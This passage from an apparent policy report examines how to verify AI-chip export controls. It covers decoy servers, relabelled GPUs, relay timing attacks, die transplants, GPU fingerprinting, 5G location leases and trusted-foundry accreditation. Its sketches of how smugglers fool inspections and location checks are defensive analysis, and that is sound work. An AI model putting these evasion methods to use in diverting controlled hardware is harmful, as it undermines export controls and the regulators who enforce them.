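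Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that servers were diverted, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did. For a regulator, the most worrying part is how little technical skill the alleged deception took. The dummies only had to look real, so nobody had to extract a key or alter firmware.

Checks on the buyer can prevent some of this. In the case of the 232 servers, described in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, three other men allegedly tried to buy the servers through a company in Thailand. The server maker, probably Supermicro, noticed that the supposed buyer wasn't included in the emails and that one of the men's companies was based in China. Employees of the chipmaker, probably Nvidia, were also suspicious, and the server maker put the order on hold and refunded a partial payment. Nvidia says this shows that its checks work. They did work on that order,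 but nobody inside the server maker is accused of helping those buyers, whereas a senior executive allegedly helped in the $2.5 billion case.

### How many servers to test

The formula for finding trojans in a random sample of n chips, 1 − (1 − fd)^n, works for decoy servers too, with f as the share of servers that are decoys and d as the chance that the test recognises a decoy. For a 95% chance of finding at least one in a large stock, inspectors would have to test this many:

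| Share of decoys | Test that always recognises a decoy | Test that recognises half | Reading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | No number is enough |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | No number is enough |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | No number is enough |

The size of the stock hardly matters, so 59 tests are about as good for 100,000 servers as for 10,000.

In the alleged warehouse scheme, the share of decoys was probably far above 5%. If nine in ten servers were dummies, a working test on two of them would have exposed the fraud 99% of the time. But if the serial numbers on the stickers matched the list, someone who read only the stickers would have found nothing wrong with any server, so d in the formula would have been zero.

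Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check labels for signs of tampering and confirm that the equipment works. They suggest screening by serial number, followed by cryptographic attestation from a chip that is switched on. A nonfunctional replica would fail attestation immediately because it has no key to sign a fresh random number. Servers in a warehouse are boxed, though, so inspectors would need to unpack their sample and bring a way to power it.

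A more elaborate replica could pass by relaying the challenge to the real GPU in China. An inspector beside the server has a good chance of detecting the relay by timing the reply. The inspector challenges one particular chip, so unless the owner has copied that chip's key, the challenge has to travel to wherever the chip is. If the chip is 3,000 kilometres away by fibre, the round trip adds at least 30 milliseconds. That delay would be obvious if genuine servers of the same model usually answered within 10 milliseconds over a direct cable. A relay is easier to hide from a remote regulator, who also has to allow for internet delays.

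### Operation Gatekeeper

While the warehouse dummies allegedly carried the labels of real hardware, Operation Gatekeeper, a US smuggling investigation that prosecutors announced in December 2025, includes an accusation that real GPUs were given false labels. According to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025), a man named Gong allegedly hired workers in warehouses around New York and New Jersey to replace Nvidia's labels on GPUs with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that didn't exist.

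Prosecutors allege that another man, Yuan, an executive at the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs and gave US authorities false information about where the GPUs were going. Both men were in custody when the US Department of Justice published its account, which stressed that the complaint was only an allegation.

A third man, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty in a related case over about $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. The shipping papers described GPUs as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers", according to the US attorney quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). According to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, Hsu inspected one shipment of chips in North Carolina on 12 November 2024,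 and it left for Singapore 13 days later as "Computer Servers" before going on to Hong Kong. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped another 32 chips in Atlanta.

Relabelling a GPU doesn't change the identity key on its die, so a customs officer who could switch on a single board would discover what it was. Few ports have the time or equipment for that. Treating an unfamiliar brand of data-centre GPU as suspicious would be easier, since so few companies make them.

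Smugglers can also leave the label unchanged and lie about the customer. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites the arrest on 1 October 2026 of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. Prosecutors allege that he used false end-user paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The paper notes that because the chips report nothing, investigators in such cases work from shipping and payment records, months or years late.

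### Moving a genuine die to another board

Chinese workshops already have much of the skill needed for a transplant. Some firms repair banned Nvidia chips, and some workshops have moved the GPUs from GeForce RTX 4090 gaming cards onto new boards with twice the original memory to make the cards more useful for AI. The converted cards work, so the 4090's GPU evidently doesn't need its original board.

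An H100 is a different product, with its memory inside the package. There is no public evidence that anyone has transplanted one to escape a safeguard, but today's H100 has no licensing rule to escape, so the lack of examples is not very reassuring. One repairer reportedly repairs 500 chips a month. If a transplant took no more work than a repair, two firms working at that rate could move ten thousand GPUs in ten months.

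A GPU transplanted to another board would keep its identity but lose whatever was on the old board, such as an external root of trust, a protected memory chip for licence records, or a tamper sensor. This would achieve little if the rule and its records were on the die. If they were on the board, only pairing the parts at the factory would prevent the owner from evading the rule this way.

A register also has to account for chips that owners report as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with ten thousand GPUs would replace about 45 a year, and a claim of 500 failures would deserve an investigation. The estimate is based on only about five replacements a year, so the rate could easily be twice as high elsewhere. A regulator could avoid relying on it by removing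 a dead chip from the register only after the owner has handed it over.

### Methods that could be ready within a year

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the US government, exporters or independent auditors could introduce in about a year. Their ratings are judgements of how well each method works in general, and the alleged dummy servers are a useful test of those ratings:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Likely result with a dead replica in a warehouse |
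|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Missed if the documents are forged |
| On-site inspection | High | Missed if inspectors only read labels |
| Remote video or a guided video tour | Medium | Missed unless staff have to switch servers on |
| Asking for random chips to be sent in | High | Found if someone tests the chips that arrive |
| Measuring response times to locate chips | High | No response, but a boxed server isn't expected to respond |

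Under one unusual proposal, the random return request, BIS would choose serial numbers from a central register, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check for replicas and swapped serial numbers, then return the chips. This would need no new hardware, and the owner would pay for transport.

A 48-hour deadline might not be short enough, since someone could fly one or two GPUs from southern China to Malaysia and post them from there. Doing that with 59 chips chosen from all over a large shipment would be much harder. Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add only a small fraction to the replacements data centres already make. That seems right if BIS takes one sample from a whole country's stock. If BIS took 59 chips a year from each site of ten thousand chips, the requests would more than double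 the 45 replacements expected there.

Location checks based on response times would be cheap compared with chipmakers' profits. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of trusted servers. But the checks begin only when someone installs and connects the chips, so they don't cover shipping or storage. BIS could close much of this gap by requiring each chip to report within, say, 60 days of delivery. A buyer that still had thousands of uninstalled servers after that would have to explain why.

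### Identifying a GPU by its quirks

A challenge based on a key can't expose an ungoverned chip that has a copy of the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising the chip itself by small differences that arise during manufacturing.

The test makes a GPU's parallel processing units race to increase a shared counter, and each unit records the value it reads. The order in which they arrive differs slightly between GPUs, so the list of values can serve as a fingerprint. The regulator supplies a number called a seed, which sets random delays and changes which threads take part. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so an owner can't reuse an old answer.

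Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs and ran the test ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs in total. They stored eight of every ten results and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. They identified the right GPU from a single run 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval lower bound of 98.5%. At that lower bound, the test would misidentify 150 GPUs in a data centre of ten thousand.

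The experiment was easier than a regulator's task because every GPU in it had a stored fingerprint, and the program only had to pick the closest match. An unregistered GPU would also have a closest match, so a regulator would need a cut-off for how close a match must be. Choosing one could be difficult, because runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a great deal. Tee and Happel haven't yet established whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes of temperature.

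Registration would also be slow, because every future challenge needs its own stored seed and each run lasts about 2.9 seconds. With one challenge a day for five years and eight runs per seed, each GPU would need nearly 12 hours of testing before sale.

The test's running time is a bigger problem for location checks. An owner who found a way to run the test 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 2,900 kilometres. Fingerprinting therefore looks more promising for an inspector who is already on site and wants to know whether a GPU is the registered one. A few milliseconds matter much less there than whether someone can imitate the fingerprint, which nobody has yet tested thoroughly.

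### A radio inside the package

Rajaraman and colleagues focus on the relay problem. Their design, 5G CATS, puts a 5G radio, an encryption circuit and a lock into the same package as the GPU. The chip answers challenges through a private 5G cell that a licensed carrier operates at the approved site. The answers bypass the owner's server, so their delay is more predictable.

Even honest answers vary, so the regulator has to set a time limit, T. If the fastest honest answer takes T_min and light travels through fibre at speed c_f, an owner can hide a relay of up to about

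d = c_f (T − T_min) / 2.

In simulation, the gap between T and T_min was 39.28 milliseconds on ordinary 5G, enough to hide a relay of 3,928 kilometres. A low-latency form of 5G reduced the gap to 2.60 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of 260 kilometres. With that version, the regulator rejected 27% of answers relayed over 150 kilometres and all of those relayed over 300 kilometres or more.

After an approved answer, the chip receives a lease, a signed permission to compute for a short time. If the chip misses a check, it stops when the lease runs out and starts again after its next approved answer. PowerCATS, an earlier design, permanently erases a key after a failed check. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied that rule to their simulated results, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. This is close to the expected number, since T rejects one honest answer in a thousand.

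To catch short relays that fail only some checks, the regulator also flags any chip with at least nine misses in its last 1,000 checks. This rule caught 14 of 20 chips with a 50-kilometre relay and all 20 at 100 kilometres. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate the chance of a false alarm at about one in a million per 1,000 checks, if misses by chips without a relay are independent. With ten thousand chips each checked every minute, that would be roughly five false alarms a year, which inspectors could manage.

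Leases handle decoys differently from inspections. A chip moved to China can't get a lease without a relay, so leaving a convincing dummy in Malaysia would no longer help the owner use the real one.

All these results come from simulating one chip on a cell with no other traffic, whereas a data centre might have thousands of chips on each cell. Rajaraman and colleagues did not simulate the check against the carrier's own records, which is meant to defeat a fake base station. A carrier influenced by a government that wanted the chips diverted might falsify those records. The design also relies on a tamper-proof package, and it can't be added to chips already sold.

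Anyone who jammed the radio signal could stop every chip at the site once its lease ran out. Longer leases would make jamming less disruptive but would also let a diverted chip run longer before it stopped.

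## Trusted foundries and accredited suppliers as a model for governed chips

A radio or a lock inside the chip's package works only if the packaging plant installs the right one and adds nothing else. Governments have the same worry about the sensitive electronics they buy, so some certify manufacturers and service providers for this work as accredited suppliers.

Accreditation means that assessors examined a named site, its staff and its processes and found that they met a standard at the time. A plant can produce sound or altered chips whether or not it is accredited, so evidence about a particular chip has to come from something like a test result or an image of the die.

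In the best-known scheme, the US Defense Department's Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits suppliers. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a component. According to *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024), assessors look for security-cleared buildings and staff, a chain-of-custody plan, quality management, process controls, and internal and external audits.

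Each accreditation covers certain services at one site. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists a GlobalFoundries plant in Vermont for masks, wafers, post-processing and brokering, but not packaging. A sound wafer from that plant could go to a packager that nobody had assessed. A change of owner can also require a new assessment. Defense and Munitions reports that SkyWater's plant in Minnesota obtained its accreditation in 2010 and had to obtain it again when SkyWater took over in 2017.

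### From IBM to 83 suppliers

The Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004 with a sole-source contract for IBM. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony summarising GAO's findings for Congress, reports that no other American company could make the advanced chips they needed. In 2006 the department began adding suppliers of older technology. DMEA now accredits designers, mask makers, foundries, packagers and testers, along with brokers and firms that combine small orders.

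In a talk, Chesebrough (2023) reported 64 accredited suppliers in August 2014 and 83, including 16 foundries, in September 2023. The number was still 83 a year later, judging by the headline of Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms; Taiwan chipmakers seek indirect orders*. It may have changed since.

The department's rules require accredited suppliers only for chips designed or adapted for a specific military use. Most chips in American weapons are ordinary commercial products, so the requirement doesn't apply to them.

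### Dependence on one advanced supplier

Government purchases account for about 2% of chip demand. Developing one advanced chip can cost up to a billion dollars. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) says that even raising an order from 10,000 units to 100,000 wouldn't justify that cost. A billion dollars spread over 100,000 chips is $10,000 each, compared with $100 each when spread over ten million phone chips. The National Academies also says that leading chip companies sometimes avoid defence business.

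The US Department of Defense relied on IBM alone for advanced chips, although an advisory board had urged it in 2005 to plan for the loss of individual suppliers. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department's strategy covered tampering and leaks but not the risk of depending on one company. Contractors made little use of the other accredited suppliers, mainly because those suppliers didn't have the technology the contractors needed.

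In October 2014 IBM announced that it was giving up chip manufacturing. It paid GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was the government of the United Arab Emirates, $1.5 billion to take the business. The deal closed in July 2015, and GAO told Congress that autumn that the department had no near-term alternative to what IBM had provided. Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, describes how the department then moved IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American arm. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes more advanced than 12 nanometres. (Figures like this no longer measure anything on the chip, but a smaller one still means a newer generation.)

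The programme was already well behind the commercial lead before that. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that its one advanced plant could not make chips below 32 nanometres, when phones already contained 10-nanometre chips. The National Academies puts the limit at 90 nanometres, an even older process, in about 2018. GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process was accredited in March 2023, when TSMC was already making the H100 with a process about three generations newer.

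A foundry can ignore the conditions on an order for 10,000 missile chips because the order is so small. Governed AI chips wouldn't have this problem, because the rule would cover millions of accelerators, which are the maker's main product. Dependence on one supplier would be a bigger problem for AI chips, though. TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, so a regulator who withdrew TSMC's accreditation would also cut off every lawful buyer. TSMC would therefore have less reason to fear a bad audit.

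### Evidence instead of clearances

The department has been trying for several years to rely less on accredited people and more on data. Modern chip plants record every step of production to keep defects down, and some of those records could also reveal tampering. For example, an unexplained delay might mean somebody set a batch aside, and a mismatch in quantities might mean the plant made extra chips.

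Defense Department officials at first planned to replace the Trusted Foundry model. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) quotes their plan to replace "outdated security protocols". Congress then asked the Air Force's chief scientist for an independent review, and a panel of 27 experts concluded that the department needed both the old model and its intended replacement. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, explains that the Trusted Foundry model mainly keeps classified designs secret. It "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice ensures the chips are sound.

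The panel also thought the department had been protecting the wrong steps. It rated mask and wafer production as the hardest stage of making an advanced chip to corrupt unnoticed. It considered design, packaging, testing and configuration riskier, though they had received less protection. The ratings rest on expert judgement rather than incident counts, but they support the view that packaging is a weak point for governed chips.

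A pilot project collected production data on three chips from two design teams and two foundries. It uncovered inconsistencies and vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed. The method still needed work, because much of the reporting was manual and companies were reluctant to share proprietary data. The pilot didn't cover packaging.

Accredited plants couldn't make one military GPS receiver chip, so the programme spent more than two years getting permission to use a commercial process. The contractors then delivered design files with important blocks missing, because other companies owned those blocks and hadn't agreed to release them, so the government couldn't rebuild the design and check it independently. AI accelerators also contain blocks from outside suppliers, and a regulator would have to settle the rights to those blocks before the chipmaker signed its contracts.

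A more basic weakness of production records is that the plant writes them, so a plant that colludes with the owner can falsify them. A regulator gets stronger evidence by choosing finished chips and examining them in its own laboratory.

### Where the two approaches stand in 2026

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.50*, an instruction issued in June 2025, keeps both approaches. It directs officials to obtain trusted chips either through accredited suppliers "where appropriate" or through long-term contracts. It also calls for evidence-based assurance, which can include security features and test results, according to ExecutiveGov. The change came late; the National Academies found in 2024 that the department was three years behind the deadline Congress had set for new security standards.

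Accredited suppliers remain the default for custom military chips. Blessing says that under a 2024 revision of the rules, a programme needs approval from the head of its military service or agency to buy from anyone else. Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, says newer NSA guidance still requires accredited processes unless a programme gets a waiver. Under the guidance, programmes should then assess the risks that accreditation does not cover.

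According to the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), GlobalFoundries has a ten-year contract worth $3.13 billion for chips at 12 nanometres and above. The US government awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 for more advanced chips. DMEA has also accredited IBM to provide security services inside another American company's advanced plant. That may be a more useful precedent for AI chips, because it adds accredited security services to a commercial factory. There is no public sign that an accredited plant makes a leading AI accelerator.

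### A governed accelerator, step by step

Someone accrediting the supply chain of a chip like the H100 would have to consider at least six kinds of work:

| Step | Who does it now | Does it need accreditation? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU die | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, with some newer chips starting in Arizona | Yes, but it is the hardest step to corrupt |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, mainly in South Korea, and Micron | Less so if the GPU encrypts and authenticates what it stores |
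| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC, in Taiwan | Yes, with sampling of finished packages |
| Key installation | Nvidia or its contractors, during manufacture | Yes, under the strictest rules |
| Board assembly | Mostly Taiwanese contractors, with plants in several countries | Only if the rule relies on parts of the board |
| Repair | Makers' service centres and independent workshops, some in China | Yes, for anyone who can authorise replacement parts |

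Key installation needs the strictest rules because a theft at that step could help a cheat the most. Someone who copies the factory's list of device secrets can forge reports from every chip on it, while altering a package compromises only one chip. Having each chip generate part of its own secret removes most of that risk, and would probably be cheaper than guarding the list for years.

The AI chip's design also determines how many companies need accreditation. If enforcement depends on an external security chip as well as the die, the regulator has to accredit the companies that make, solder on and replace that chip.

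Defense Department officials say 88% of chip production and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing happen outside the United States, Army Technology reports. Those figures cover all microelectronics, not just AI chips. A federal programme was meant to build up advanced packaging in the United States, but GAO reported in August 2026 that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused the programme's awards.

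An American accreditor would therefore have to work mainly in Taiwan, and couldn't apply the existing standard there unchanged. American security clearances are for American citizens, and Coleman calls controls built around cleared staff incompatible with the most advanced plants, which are highly automated. The accreditor would instead need access to production data and the right to take finished chips away and cut them open.

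### TSMC and Huawei

A foundry that does everything right in its own facilities can still be wrong about who its customer is. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. American rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die.

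Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million of the dies.

The customer gave a false account of who the chips were for, but nobody has suggested that TSMC made them badly. An inspector comparing the dies with the design file would have found a perfect match, and an audit of the plant's staff, locks and custody records would have found no problems.

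A smuggler could use the same method to avoid governance altogether, by having a front company order an accelerator with no licence check in its design. But the foundry can see the layout, and a large AI processor is hard to disguise as another kind of chip. Accreditation should therefore require the foundry to find out what a chip is for and who will receive it.

The Commerce Department moved in this direction in January 2025, when it told foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. One way to overcome that presumption is for an approved packaging company to confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The department is in effect accrediting packagers to count transistors, which suits a governed chip better than accrediting them to keep secrets. The count would have caught an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, but a designer could try to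 stay under the limit by splitting a large processor across several smaller dies.

### Whether rival states can trust the same chip

Accreditation works for the Defense Department because one government writes the standard, inspects the suppliers and uses the chips. A US regulator enforcing export controls is in a similar position, since only the regulator needs to be satisfied that the chip implements the rule. The buyer may still fear hidden functions, but the regulator can allow the sale without resolving those fears.

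Under a treaty, China and the United States would both have to trust the same chip, and American accreditation might make China trust it less. Security clearances that reassure the United States would suggest to China that the cleared staff answer to the American government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes background checks for the opposite purpose, to find factory staff with links to intelligence agencies. The Trusted Foundry model also exists largely to stop outsiders from seeing a chip's design, which a rival state would need to see before it could trust the chip.

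Aarne and Petrie avoid some of the difficulty by putting the rules in a separate guarantee processor, which sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. A simple guarantee processor might not need the latest manufacturing process, so older plants in several countries could make it. But because the rules are no longer on the AI chip's die, the regulator again has to worry about the wiring between two chips, and the enclosure has to keep the owner away from that wiring.

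Caliptra and similar projects are a start toward a published design for the guarantee processor, but a published design can still contain a planted flaw. Aarne and Petrie give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers that many people suspect the NSA of weakening. They think sufficiently suspicious states might insist on designing a new chip together, with each side justifying every choice it makes. That would work better for logic, where engineers can prove some things mathematically, than for the enclosure, because physical tamper protection is a much less developed science.

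Under jointly watched production, inspectors from each bloc would be present throughout, cameras would record the work, and an organisation other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie also suggest locking the factory's machines so that they can't make another design without an international inspector's approval. Such a lock would have helped against a customer like Sophgo, though Aarne and Petrie propose it for the guarantee processor's plant and not for TSMC's main lines. Monitoring is least likely to catch a small change that takes seconds and looks like normal work. TSMC's other customers would also object to having foreign officials near their designs.

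Under **random destructive sampling**, each side would pick finished devices and examine them in its own laboratory, so it wouldn't have to trust anyone else's inspectors. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling one device in a thousand. With 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of picking at least one is 63% (their footnote mislabels this as the chance of picking none). That chance rises to 95% with 3,000 compromised devices and falls to under 10% with 100. For a million $30,000 accelerators, the sample would cost $30 million, or 0.1% of their value.

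They would also let inspectors save money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten of those, the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 compromised devices would drop from 63% to under 10%. The saving doesn't seem worth that drop, at least for tampering that only imaging can reveal. Imaging also requires a trusted design file and can miss lookalike cells, so sampling is much more convincing when the design is open.

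**Separate hardware from each side.** A device could have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that do the same job, and it could lock if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, unless they thought the blocs were colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest, with illustrative figures, that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

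Duplication protects against a chip that secretly permits too much, but not against sabotage. Either bloc could design its processor to disagree when it receives a secret signal, which would lock every device that contained it. A country that runs its economy or armed forces on these chips might fear sabotage more.

The network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose could not switch off the chips if they only observed them. Both sides would vet these devices, so neither would need to trust the accelerator's manufacturer much. The two sides would probably also need a small computing cluster that both could guard, to analyse the readings without exposing secrets. The strongest taps require new hardware around the chip.

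The best approach for an agreement between rivals is probably to use a small monitoring device with an open design and have both sides take random samples of the devices. Accrediting an accelerator's whole supply chain would require each government to trust too many foreign companies. A small monitor has far fewer suppliers, and its designers don't have commercial secrets to protect, as Nvidia does.

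The U.S. Defense Department needed more than two years to get one GPS chip into a commercial plant, even though it was dealing with its own suppliers under its own rules. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of their system could scale up fairly quickly, but the Defense Department's experience suggests it would take longer.
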